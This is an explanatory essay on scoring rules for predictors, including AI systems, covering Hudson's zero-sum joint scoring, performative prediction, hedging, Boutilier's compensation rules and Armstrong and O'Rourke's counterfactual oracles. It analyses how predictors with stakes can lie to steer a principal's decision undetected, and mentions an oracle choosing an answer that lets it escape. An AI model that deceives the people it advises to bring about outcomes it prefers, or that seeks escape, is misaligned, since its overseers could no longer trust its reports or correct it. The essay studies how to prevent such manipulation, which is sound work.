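# Zero-sum scoring of predictors that care about more than their own score

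## How scoring predictors against each other removes the reward for manipulation

In zero-sum scoring, a principal (a person or body with a decision to make) asks two or more predictors, which may be people or AI systems, what would follow from each action it could take. The principal takes one of the actions, observes the outcome, and pays each predictor its score, which is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the payments add up to zero. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proves that predictors that care only about their own score have no reason to steer the principal's decision under this scheme. No comparable scheme can achieve this with a single predictor.

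Many forecasters care about more than their own score. A consultant may own shares in a firm that would profit from one of the options. How much of Hudson's guarantee still holds in such cases depends on how it works. The guarantee stems from the older problem of how to reward a single forecaster for telling the truth.

### Paying one forecaster

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. By the account of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's answer was the quadratic score, which the forecasting site Good Judgment Open still uses. Written so that higher is better, it is

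s = 1 − (x − p)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gives to an event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the true chance is q. The score will be 1 − (1 − p)² with probability q and 1 − p² with probability 1 − q. Averaging the two and collecting terms gives

expected s = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

If the forecaster cannot affect the event, it controls only the last term. Reporting p = q makes that term zero, and any other report lowers the expected score by (p − q)². Someone who believes 0.60 and reports 0.80 loses 0.04 on average. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when, as here, only reporting the true belief maximizes the expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

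The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, from zero for a certainty to a maximum of 0.25 for a coin toss. An honest forecaster can therefore expect a score of 0.75 on a coin toss and 0.91 on an event with a probability of 0.90 or 0.10. This difference is harmless when the event is tomorrow's rain, because forecasting the weather doesn't change it.

### Forecasts that change the event

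*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026) list everyday examples in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, including a Covid-19 forecast that sets off a lockdown and a traffic forecast that prevents a jam by sending drivers another way. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice five times, each time with an AI prediction of what they would do. The system never updated its predictions, but its accuracy could still rise because the participants adapted their behavior to it.

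Once a forecast can move q, a strictly proper score no longer guarantees honesty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a bank run. Readers react, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The three honest announcements, meaning those that still hold after readers have reacted, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic score, the best of these are 0.1 and 0.9, which each earn 0.91 on average. Announcing a run as certain makes the true chance of a run f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946. A forecast of 1 earns 1 if the run comes and 0 if it does not, so its expected score is also 0.946. The announcement with the highest expected score is therefore both false and the most damaging to the bank. Oesterheld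 and colleagues show more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring report is almost never honest.

A predictor that gave only self-consistent answers would still have to choose among them. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards that choice as the real danger, since a capable system could use it to bring about outcomes it likes. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities determined by a rule set in advance.

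### Why asking about each action is not enough

Another remedy is to ask for conditional predictions, which forecast what will happen under each action the principal might take. If a forecast affects the world only through the principal's response, fixing that response removes the forecast's influence. The actions have to be specific enough, because a predictor asked only about restaurants, and not about dishes, can still have some influence on what a diner orders. But the principal can take only one action, so it can check only the forecast for that action.

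Hudson illustrates the problem with an example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A predictor asked for a single number gets its best expected score by forecasting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. Its expected quadratic score is then 1 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.87. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care, which cuts the risk to 20%, and scores less than 1 − 0.16 − 0.25 = 0.59.

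Asking for two conditional forecasts does not help. If the predictor honestly forecasts a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the unit gives the care, and the predictor's expected score is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. If it instead puts the risk with care at 95%, the unit withholds the care, so the false forecast is never tested and carries no penalty. Only the honest 90% forecast is scored, and the expected score rises to 0.91.

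The same thing happens with the logarithmic score, in an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm. A principal wants a good outcome, which has a chance of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under the other. An honest predictor has an expected score of log 0.5, or about −0.69 in natural logarithms. If it reports 0.2 for the better action and stays honest about the worse one, the principal takes the worse one, and the predictor's expected score rises to 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75, or about −0.56. The score rises because the outcome of the worse action is easier to predict.

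Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a lone predictor, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a principal who always takes the best-looking action ends up with the best one. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so that the principal need not write its own preferences into the payment. Hudson reviews two solutions that others had found, both with drawbacks. The principal can randomize, giving every action some chance so that any forecast might be tested, but the intensive care unit would then sometimes have to withhold care deliberately. Or the principal can pay the predictor in proportion to how good the outcome is, but this requires it to put a value on outcomes, which is often hard.

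### Subtracting the rival's score

Hudson instead adds a second predictor. A predictor's raw score is its ordinary accuracy score for the action taken. Two predictors with raw scores s₁ and s₂ receive zero-sum scores of s₁ − s₂ and s₂ − s₁. With more than two predictors, each receives its raw score minus the average raw score of the others.

The principal now has several forecasts for each action and needs a rule for combining them. Under the optimistic rule, it judges each action by its most favorable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. Under the mean rule, it judges each action by the average of its forecasts.

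In a small example that illustrates the proof, action A gives a good outcome with probability 0.60 and action B with probability 0.50. The principal wants the good outcome, and two predictors know both probabilities. An honest lone predictor would expect a quadratic score of 0.76 if the principal took A and 0.75 if it took B, so any reason to argue for B must come from something other than the raw score.

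Let the principal take an action whose true chance of a good outcome is q, and let the predictors' forecasts for it be p₁ and p₂. Predictor 1 then expects

[1 − q(1 − q) − (p₁ − q)²] − [1 − q(1 − q) − (p₂ − q)²] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Predictor 1 has no control over p₂, so it can treat its rival's error as a constant, and its best report for the action taken is p₁ = q. The uncertainty term also cancels. Steering the principal to a more predictable action raises both raw scores by the same amount, and making the world harder to predict lowers both by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. In the intensive care unit, a lie that raised both predictors' raw scores from 0.84 to 0.91 would gain neither of them anything.

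The argument is still incomplete, because predictor 2's error may be larger for one action than for another. If predictor 2 were badly wrong about B and right about A, predictor 1 would gain if the decision-maker chose B. The proof has to show that such a situation cannot last.

### The proof in steps

Hudson looks at equilibria, sets of reports from which no predictor can gain by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, each predictor's expected score is zero. This is because a predictor that reports honestly about every action has no error of its own, so the formula above gives it at least zero whichever action the principal takes. Each predictor's expected score in equilibrium must therefore be at least zero, and since the scores add up to zero, it must be exactly zero.

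Suppose that in some equilibrium under the optimistic rule, one predictor overstates B at 0.70 and the principal takes B. The other predictor can truthfully report 0.50. The principal still takes B, because it goes by the most favorable forecast, and the honest predictor expects a score of (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04. That is more than zero, so the original reports were not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any forecast that makes an action look better than A really is.

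Suppose instead that a predictor understates A, putting it at 0.40. By the previous step, no forecast for any option is above 0.60. The other predictor can therefore report 0.60 for A, and under the optimistic rule that one forecast is enough to get A chosen. Its expected score is (0.40 − 0.60)² = 0.04, which is again more than zero.

In every remaining equilibrium, both predictors report 0.60 for A and the principal takes A. Honest reporting of everything is one such equilibrium. Forecasts for B are never scored, so a predictor neither gains nor loses by being honest about B. Hudson points out that there is still a limit on how wrong these forecasts can be. In the example, if predictor 1 puts B at b, predictor 2 can get B chosen by reporting slightly more than 0.60 for it, with an error of about (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.01. Predictor 2 then outscores predictor 1 whenever (b − 0.50)² is larger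 than that. Equilibrium forecasts for B must therefore lie between 0.40 and 0.60.

Hudson calls this combination of properties "quasi-strictly proper": honest reporting is an equilibrium, every equilibrium leads to the best action with honest forecasts for it, and lying about other actions brings no gain. A principal can get fully honest forecasts for more actions by randomizing, and it only has to randomize among actions it finds acceptable. Another rule strictly rewards honesty about everything by always choosing an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. This rule is fragile because the slightest noise in the reports leads the principal to choose an arbitrary action.

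The optimistic rule may be hard to follow in practice, because a principal with two conflicting forecasts must ignore the more pessimistic one, however good that predictor's record. With exactly two predictors, the mean rule works as well, provided the principal's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, a standard condition met by anyone who maximizes expected utility. Under this rule, a predictor may have to misreport one forecast to counter the other predictor's misreport. Say predictor 1 reports 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B. If predictor 2 honestly reports 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, the averages are 0.40 and 0.50, and the principal takes B. But if predictor 2 lowers its report for B to 0.20, the averages are 0.40 and 0.35. The principal then takes A, so predictor 2's false forecast for B goes untested. Predictor 2 expects a score of (0.20 − 0.60)² = 0.16 and predictor 1 expects to lose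 the same amount, which gives predictor 1 a strong reason to correct its forecast for A.

With three or more predictors, a single predictor cannot always outweigh the others, and the mean rule has equilibria in which every predictor understates the value of the best action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024, preprint) shows that these equilibria disappear if groups of predictors can change their reports together, because all the others can jointly exploit a dishonest predictor. This cooperation helps the principal only because each member of the group still pursues its own score.

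### Only zero-sum scores will do

Hudson also proved a converse, that a symmetric scoring rule must be zero-sum if it has the properties above when paired with some decision rule. This result needs a condition missing from the preprint. Quasi-strict properness concerns only equilibrium behavior, so one could alter a zero-sum score for reports that never occur in equilibrium and keep the property. The extra condition is that, whichever action the principal takes, each predictor does strictly best by reporting honestly about that action. In the published paper, Hudson includes this condition in the definition of "jointly quasi-strictly proper" and also allows an added term that depends only on the rivals' reports, which a predictor cannot influence. The main theorems set that term to zero.

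Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so someone has to choose zero-sum scoring deliberately. By the theorem, any symmetric score that keeps these properties both for predictors with outside interests and for predictors without them must be zero-sum. Any improvement would therefore have to come from outside that family, for instance from payments that depend on which action the principal takes or which outcome follows.

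### What the proof takes for granted

Hudson assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and so share the same beliefs. The step in which an honest predictor gains from a rival's error depends on this assumption. Hudson leaves relaxing it to future work. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), which builds on the mechanism to elicit simplified forecasts, still cites the result for two agents with the same beliefs.

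The predictors also act separately. Equilibrium requires only that no predictor can gain by changing its own report alone, and even where Hudson lets groups form, the members cannot pay one another or trade favors.

Finally, the proof assumes that the predictors value only their scores. Each step of the proof relies on the inference that a predictor will change its report if doing so could get it a higher score. This inference fails for a predictor with a stake, which is a value it places on an action or an outcome apart from its score. Subtracting the rival's score does not cancel a stake, because it cancels only what enters both raw scores equally, and a stake is not part of either score.

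## Formal analysis: a predictor that prefers some outcomes

A stake does no harm as long as the forecast cannot change anything. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and will receive a bonus worth v in score units if it happens. With a quadratic score and a report of p, the forecaster expects a total of

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² + qv.

The bonus adds qv to the expected payoff whatever the report is, so the best report is still p = q. For the same reason, a farmer whose crop depends on rain can forecast rain as honestly as anyone else. Subtracting a rival's score doesn't change the best report, because the forecaster can't control that score either.

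This reasoning assumes that the forecaster simply adds up expected amounts and that the report has no effect on the event. If either assumption fails, the stake matters again.

### Hedging

Most people value an extra dollar less when they already have more, which makes them risk-averse. A risk-averse forecaster who gets a bonus if an event happens can use the score as insurance. The forecaster understates the chance of the event, and so earns more from the score if the event doesn't happen and there is no bonus.

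Kadane and Winkler analyzed this in a 1988 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. Kadane and Winkler compared scoring rules with two other ways of getting an expert to state a probability, lotteries and promissory notes. All three produce honest reports if the expert values money linearly, meaning every dollar is worth the same. If the expert values money nonlinearly, lotteries still produce honest reports under what they call the no-stakes condition, where the expert has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules do not, although the distortion disappears as the payments shrink toward zero. If the expert values money nonlinearly and also has an outside stake in the event, all three methods can produce false reports.

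Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, extended the analysis to all proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events and all risk-averse forecasters. They proved that a bonus for the event lowers the report. Under the quadratic score, a report of p earns 2p − 1 more if the event happens than if it does not. With a bonus of 0.5, a report of 0.25 therefore earns the same total whether or not the event happens. A forecaster who believes 0.25 will report it, but one with a higher belief will report too little and one with a lower belief will report too much. With a bonus of 1, any belief short of certainty leads to a report that is too low.

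An original calculation gives a sense of the size. Take a forecaster who believes 0.60, values money by its logarithm and has no other wealth. With a bonus of b, the best report r is the one that maximizes

0.6 log(b + 1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.4 log(1 − r²).

Without a bonus this is about 0.56, and with a bonus of 1 it is about 0.42. Making the payments tiny would not solve the problem. If the forecaster had other wealth of 1, the bonus would double it, so an extra cent would be worth half as much if the event happened as if it did not. The forecaster would then treat odds of 1.5 to 1 as odds of 0.75 to 1, and report 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43.

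Armantier and Treich also let the forecaster bet on the event. For a range of beliefs, the best report is then the probability at which the bet breaks even (0.50 for a bet at even odds). The forecaster adjusts the size of the bet to the belief and uses the score only to hedge, so no one can tell from the report which belief in that range the forecaster holds.

They also point out that some markets themselves give forecasters a stake in the outcome. If each forecaster pays the score of the one before, that payment depends on the outcome. Zero-sum scoring has the same feature, but it causes no trouble when the rival is honest. A predictor that also reports honestly then has a zero-sum score of zero whatever happens, because the two reports are identical. Any other report makes the score risky and lowers its average, so even a risk-averse predictor does best to be honest. An outside stake brings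 back the insurance motive, because shading the report slightly barely lowers the average score and raises the score when the bonus fails to come.

Armantier and Treich assume throughout that forecasters cannot affect the event, so all of this applies even without that influence. The analysis below excludes hedging by measuring stakes and scores in units that the predictor values linearly.

### When the forecast guides a decision

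The Dartmouth's *Chen analyzes proper scoring rule* (2011) describes computer scientist Yiling Chen's example of a betting market on the number of flu cases. If the Centers for Disease Control used the market's forecast to decide how much vaccine to buy, a vaccine maker would gain by pushing the forecast up. Even a risk-neutral maker would have this incentive, because its stake in vaccine sales now affects which forecast it wants to report. Chen thought it was probably impossible to design a mechanism that solved this problem, and that the more important question was how to limit the manipulation.

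Under zero-sum scoring, one can calculate the limit. The calculations below are original and not published findings. They add a stake to Hudson's model.

In the running example, action A gives a good outcome with probability 0.60 and action B with probability 0.50. Suppose predictor 1 places a value of v on the principal taking B, while predictor 2 does not care which action the principal takes and reports honestly. Predictor 1's expected payoff is −(p − 0.60)² if the principal takes A and v − (p − 0.50)² if the principal takes B, where p is its forecast for the action taken.

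With honest reports, predictor 1's score is zero under both actions. Hudson's proof depends on this indifference, but it also means that the score gives predictor 1 no reason to prefer A. Any stake in the outcome, however small, therefore determines which action predictor 1 prefers, and only the score it would lose by lying can deter it from doing so.

In a 2024 online discussion of Hudson's result, a reader wanted to use zero-sum scoring in logical inductors, which are algorithms that form their beliefs through an internal market of traders. The reader wrote that this would stop a trader from steering decisions to make the world more predictable, but would leave any incentives that came from the trader's preferences over the world. Hudson's experiments showed that zero-sum training can remove manipulation that a model has already learned. But they used a toy environment where the training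 objective was the score alone, so they do not settle whether zero-sum training would work on a predictor that also cares about outcomes.

### What a lie costs under the optimistic rule

Under the optimistic rule, predictor 1 cannot change the principal's choice by understating A, because the honest rival reports 0.60 for A. Predictor 1 must overstate B instead. If it reports just above 0.60 for B, the principal takes B, observes the outcome and scores the false forecast. The expected loss is (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.01, so predictor 1 gains from lying if v is more than 0.01. The principal then has a 0.50 chance of a good outcome instead of 0.60.

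Predictor 2 has no reason to prevent this, because its honest forecast for B gains it 0.01 on average from predictor 1, and it would gain nothing if the principal took A.

Lying still lowers a predictor's score more when it has a rival than when it is alone. If B's probability were lowered to 0.40, A and B would be equally easy to predict. A lone predictor with an ordinary quadratic score could then report 0.39 for A and the honest 0.40 for B. The principal would take B and never test the forecast for A, and the predictor's expected score would be 0.76, the same as with honest reports. Any stake, however small, would make the lie worthwhile. With an honest rival and the optimistic rule, the predictor would have to forecast more than 0.60 for B, which would lower its expected score by about 0.04.

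More generally, let d be the gap between the best action's chance of a good outcome and that of the action the predictor favors, and let the principal multiply all scores by k. The lie then costs k·d², and it pays when

v > k·d².

Solving for d shows that the predictor gains by steering the principal to its favored action whenever the gap d is smaller than √(v/k). A single such predictor can lower the principal's chance of a good outcome by up to about √(v/k). For a stake of v = 0.04, that is 0.20 at k = 1 and 0.02 at k = 100. Halving the possible loss requires quadrupling the scale k.

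Raising k costs the principal nothing directly, since the payments still add up to zero and two predictors with identical reports owe each other nothing. But it increases the penalty for honest mistakes. A predictor that is off by 0.10 loses an average of 1 to an accurate rival at k = 100, compared with 0.01 at k = 1, so a predictor that is unsure of its beliefs may decline to take part. The principal could instead try to offset the stake with a separate payment, but it would need to know how large the stake is.

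The square-root limit applies to a stake in the action itself, such as a consultant's shares in the firm that would carry out B. A predictor may instead care about the outcome that the principal is trying to influence, and place a value of u on the bad outcome. Lying to steer the principal from A to B raises the probability of the bad outcome by d, which is worth u·d to the predictor but lowers its expected score by k·d². The predictor gains by lying only if u is more than k·d, so the principal can lose at most about u/k. For u = 0.04 and k = 1, that is 0.04, compared with 0.20 for a stake of the same size in the action. In the running example, the predictor would have to value the bad outcome at more than 0.10 to gain by lying. A predictor that values the good outcome wants the same action as the principal, so it has no reason to steer the principal elsewhere.

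### The logarithmic score

Switching to the logarithmic score does not remove the problem. If B's true probability is 0.50 and a predictor reports 0.60, its expected loss against an honest rival is

0.5 log(0.50/0.60) + 0.5 log(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.020.

This is about twice the penalty under the quadratic score, but a principal could get the same effect by setting k = 2. Under any smooth strictly proper score, small lies lower the expected score very little, because the expected score is highest at the honest report and a smooth curve is nearly flat around its highest point.

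The logarithmic score does make a real difference when a lie hides a rare disaster. Suppose A is safe with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.95. A predictor that favors B has to forecast slightly more than 0.999 for it. Under the quadratic score this costs about 0.049², or 0.0024. Under the logarithmic score it costs

0.95 log(0.95/0.999) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.001) ≈ 0.148,

which is about 60 times as much. The predictor has put the chance of a disaster at about one in a thousand when it is really one in twenty, and the logarithmic score penalizes that kind of error heavily.

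### Two predictors with the same stake

Suppose that, under the quadratic score with k = 1, both predictors value B at v, as two consultants might if they owned shares in the same firm. Each reports 0.49 for A and the honest 0.50 for B. The principal takes B, as both predictors wanted, and can check only the forecasts for B. Both predictors score zero.

Hudson's proof rules out such reports when predictors care only about their scores, because either one could raise its expected score by correcting its forecast for A. If predictor 2 switches to 0.60, the principal takes A, and predictor 2 expects a score of (0.49 − 0.60)² = 0.0121 but loses v. When v is more than 0.0121, neither predictor gains by changing its report alone, so the false reports are an equilibrium.

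When the reports for A are just below 0.50, the threshold falls to about 0.01, the same as for a lone biased predictor with an honest rival. But the lie now carries no scoring penalty, and the principal can't detect it because it never finds out how A would have done. If a predictor instead kept overstating B, a principal who made many such decisions would notice that B did worse than forecast.

Honest reporting by both predictors is not an equilibrium if v is above 0.01, since either could gain by overstating B. The one that did so would lose 0.01 to the other, so each would prefer that the other do it. If both understate A instead, neither takes this loss. This requires no binding agreement, only that each expects the other to do the same.

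The principal could sometimes take the action that looks worse, and over time it would notice that A did better than forecast. This would expose the lie but leave the incentive to lie, because a predictor that corrected its forecast for A would still make the principal take A most of the time. Adding a third predictor without the stake would help more. Under the optimistic rule, its honest forecast of 0.60 for A would lead the principal to take A, and it would gain 0.0121 for the correction. The other two could then get B taken only if one of them overstated its forecast for B and lost the 0.01.

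### Predictors with opposite stakes

A principal might hope to protect itself by choosing predictors with conflicting interests. Suppose predictor 1 values B at 0.04 and predictor 2 values A at 0.02. Each reports honestly on the action it does not favor, but predictor 2 reports 0.65 for A and predictor 1 reports just above 0.65 for B, so the principal takes B.

Predictor 1 expects 0.04 − 0.15² = 0.0175. If it let the principal take A, it would earn only 0.05² = 0.0025 from its rival's overstatement. Predictor 2 earns 0.15² = 0.0225 from predictor 1's overstatement. If it raised its forecast for A enough to make the principal take A, it would expect only 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.0175. Neither can gain by changing its report, so this is an equilibrium. The principal takes the worse action because of a forecast that is wrong by 0.15, compared with 0.10 when the rival was honest.

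The quality of the actions has surprisingly little influence on who wins. Suppose the bidding has reached a forecast of h. To win, predictor 1 has to accept a loss of (h − 0.50)² on its own forecast for B and give up the (h − 0.60)² it would have earned from predictor 2's forecast for A. Predictor 2 faces the same two amounts with the roles reversed. The hurdle is therefore the same for both:

(h − 0.50)² + (h − 0.60)².

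Once the stake in B is above 0.01, the predictor with the larger stake gets its way, whichever action is better.

### The mean rule

A single biased predictor with an honest rival loses score by lying under the optimistic rule, but under the mean rule it can lie without losing any. Suppose A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.55, and only predictor 1 has a stake in B. Predictor 1 reports 0 for A and the honest 0.55 for B. If predictor 2 is honest about both, the averages are 0.30 for A and 0.55 for B, so the principal takes B. The principal scores only the forecasts for B, which are both correct, so predictor 1 loses nothing and any stake above zero is enough to make it prefer lying.

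Predictor 2 could have profited from the lie. If it had reported 0.60 for A and 0 for B, the averages would have been 0.30 for A and 0.275 for B. The principal would have taken A, and predictor 2 would have won 0.60² = 0.36 from predictor 1. Hudson's result for the mean rule relies on the threat of such responses.

But predictor 2 has to anticipate the lie and respond with its own, which is risky. If predictor 1 expects this response, it can report 0 for A and 0.61 for B. The averages become 0.30 for A and 0.305 for B, so the principal chooses B, and predictor 2 is scored on its forecast of 0 for B. It loses 0.55² − 0.06², or about 0.30.

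In this example, a stake of any size rules out every equilibrium in which the principal takes A. Predictor 2 can always score at least zero by being honest, so predictor 1 could not score above zero in such an equilibrium. But predictor 1 could always do better by reporting 0 for A and, for B, either 0.55 or whatever higher figure was needed to get B chosen. It would need a higher figure only if predictor 2 had understated B, and its own error would then be smaller than predictor 2's. Predictor 1 would therefore get B without lowering its score.

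Relying on the rival's response is therefore risky for the principal. A rival that is honest out of habit offers no protection under the mean rule, but under the optimistic rule its honesty makes the lying predictor lose score. If one predictor may have a stake in the outcome, ignoring the more pessimistic forecast prevents that predictor from blocking the best action without losing score.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

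*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a different way to keep a forecaster from influencing its readers. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions. After the paper's counterfactual oracle answers, a random event determines whether anyone will see the answer. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. An oracle that maximizes only its reward will therefore forecast what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

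In a test of the idea, a small neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that people could read partly fulfilled themselves. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was hidden, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction.

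The design also requires some testing that a principal might want to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle will give useful answers about whether a medical treatment works only if people actually try the treatment when the answer is hidden. This resembles the randomization a principal needs with a lone predictor, because in both cases the principal has to take an action without having read the forecast for that action.

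Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which at least one possible answer would let the oracle escape, and an ordinary oracle would choose it because escape brings the highest reward. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to choose that answer, since it gets no reward when someone reads what it wrote. The argument fails if the oracle values something besides reward. Its score is zero whether the answer people read is true or false, so it loses no reward by lying to bring about an outcome it prefers.

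Lying still lowers the oracle's expected score slightly, because the oracle has to answer before it knows whether anyone will read the answer. Suppose the system hides 1% of answers and tests the forecast for B in those cases. By the same kind of calculation as before, overstating B by 0.10 lowers the expected score by 0.01 × 0.10² = 0.0001, while the lie can influence the principal in the other 99% of cases. The oracle therefore gains by lying for any stake above about 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold under zero-sum scoring with the optimistic rule. Multiplying the reward by 100 would raise the threshold to the same level. But if the oracle could work out in advance whether people would read its answer, it could lie only in those cases without lowering its score, and no multiplier would deter it.

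A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online post about the design, also concluded that the oracle would be safe only if it cared about its reward on the question it was given "and nothing else". The commenter thought this might be hard to ensure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies less on the oracle's goals. It can choose only from a short list of answers that people already consider safe, so it can't send a long, manipulative message. This would not stop a predictor with a stake in the outcome from steering a choice between A and B, because it can recommend the wrong one in a single word.

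## Formal analysis: how far payments can offset a stake in the decision

A principal that knows what a predictor stands to gain from a decision can deduct that amount from the predictor's pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out how to do this for a single expert. In his example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

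Boutilier gives no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose a ceremony in the park is worth 1 to the mayor if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while one in the hall is worth 0.60 either way. The mayor then rents the hall if the chance of rain is 0.40 or more. The kickback is worth 0.05 in score units, the mayor pays the quadratic score, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.30.

An honest report has an expected score of 1 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.79. A report of 0.40 lowers this by 0.10², to 0.78, but the forecaster also receives the kickback, for a total of 0.83. The forecaster therefore lies, and the mayor gets 0.60 instead of an expected 0.70.

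Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule. The mayor still pays the quadratic score, but deducts 0.05 whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's total is an ordinary proper score. A report of 0.40 now earns the forecaster 0.78 in total, and an honest report earns 0.79.

Boutilier proved that nothing else works. A payment rule makes honesty optimal for every possible belief if and only if it has the form

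payment = proper score − the expert's own benefit from the decision taken.

If that benefit also depends on the outcome, the deduction must too. The expert cares about the total of payment and benefit, so that total has to be a proper score.

The mayor can keep her threshold secret, since she only has to promise to deduct the benefit of whichever decision she takes. Secrecy without a deduction is weaker, because a forecaster with a rough idea of the threshold would still skew some reports, despite being less sure which lie would work.

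An expert who is free to refuse may cost more. If it expects the principal to choose its favorite decision anyway, it will take part only if being honest leaves it at least as well off as that decision would. The cheapest way to guarantee this is for the principal to pay the difference between what the expert's favorite decision is worth to it and what the decision taken is worth to it. In the example, the mayor would pay the forecaster 0.05 for using the park and nothing for renting the hall. The forecaster then gets a total of 0.05 in every case, so it has no reason to lie but no positive reason to be honest either. Boutilier advises principals to pick experts whose stakes are small or aligned with their own, or employees who can't refuse.

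### When the principal knows the stake only roughly

Suppose the mayor knows only that the kickback is worth between 0.03 and 0.07. Boutilier calls the width of this range δ, here 0.04. If the principal picks a figure from each such range and deducts it, an expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, because the principal may underestimate the benefit of one decision and overestimate the benefit of another, each by up to δ. The limit falls to δ if the principal always picks the same point in each range, such as the midpoint.

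This also means that an expert facing midpoint deductions will misreport by at most √(2δ/m), where m is the curvature of the score (the second derivative of the expected score of an honest report). For the quadratic score, m is 2, so the limit is √0.04 = 0.20. The square root appears for the same reason as in the bound for zero-sum scoring.

The principal loses at most the size of the lie multiplied by the rate at which the values of the two decisions diverge and by a factor that depends on the number of possible outcomes. The mayor is indifferent between the park and the hall at the threshold, so a lie that moves the report from just below the threshold to just above it barely harms her.

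A lie is also harmless if it doesn't change the decision. The score therefore needs to be steep only near the thresholds where the decision changes, and steepest at those where a wrong decision harms the principal most. Boutilier shows that for scores whose expected value has a sharp corner, the size of the lie shrinks in proportion to δ instead of its square root. One version of his theorem requires corners everywhere, which no convex curve can have, but his local version requires them only at the thresholds, where the principal can put them.

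An original calculation shows how much this can save. Say the mayor deducts 0.05 and the kickback is really worth 0.07, so that 0.02 of the stake remains. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster will raise the report to 0.40 whenever the true belief is within √0.02, or about 0.14, of the threshold. Now let the mayor add a bet that applies only to reports of 0.40 or more, in which the forecaster wins 0.60 if it rains and loses 0.40 if it doesn't. To a forecaster who believes q, the bet is worth

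0.60q − 0.40(1 − q) = q − 0.40.

The bet attracts only forecasters who believe the chance of rain is above 0.40. Someone whose belief is d below the threshold now loses d² + d by crossing it, which is more than 0.02 unless d is less than about 0.02. The mayor's largest possible loss therefore falls from 0.14 to 0.02. Without the bet, she would have to multiply the quadratic score by about 52 to get the same protection.

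### A limit on every payment rule

A principal often has no estimate of each predictor's stake and knows, at best, a limit on the total of the stakes. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes asked how well any payment rule can do under these conditions.

In the model, several predictors report the probability of an event, and the principal then chooses an amount, such as how much to spend on flood barriers. A target function f gives the amount the principal would choose if it knew everyone's true beliefs. Each predictor privately gains or loses a fixed sum for every unit the principal spends. The absolute values of these stakes add up to at most γ, and the principal has a total budget of β for paying the predictors. It can design both the payments and the decision rule, which may differ from f to allow for lies. The predictors may disagree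 about the probability, whereas Hudson's proof requires them to have the same beliefs.

Wüthrich and colleagues proved that no design always achieves the target unless the target doesn't depend on the reports. However small the stakes and however large the budget, there are beliefs for which every equilibrium distorts the decision. This is again because a tiny lie barely lowers the predictor's expected payment, while its effect on the decision, and so on the predictor's gain, is proportional to the lie's size.

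They also found a lower limit on the distortion. For some beliefs, it is at least

(1/16) × (γ/β) × Δ,

minus a correction that becomes negligible when the stakes are small. Δ is the sensitivity of the target function. To define it, let k predictors change their reports one after another in random order, each by at most h, and let Λ be the largest total movement in the decision that this can cause on average. Then Δ is the largest value of

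Λ² / (h × k × log 3k)

over all choices of k and h. If spending rises in a straight line with the average report of n predictors, with slope ℓ, then Δ is roughly ℓ²/n. The slope counts twice because a more responsive decision makes lying more tempting and also makes each lie do more damage.

All-or-nothing decisions are the worst case. If the target jumps by d at some threshold, the distortion can be at least d/16 for any budget and any stake above zero. This is compatible with Boutilier's bound on the principal's loss, because a lie close to a threshold can reverse the decision completely while causing the principal little loss.

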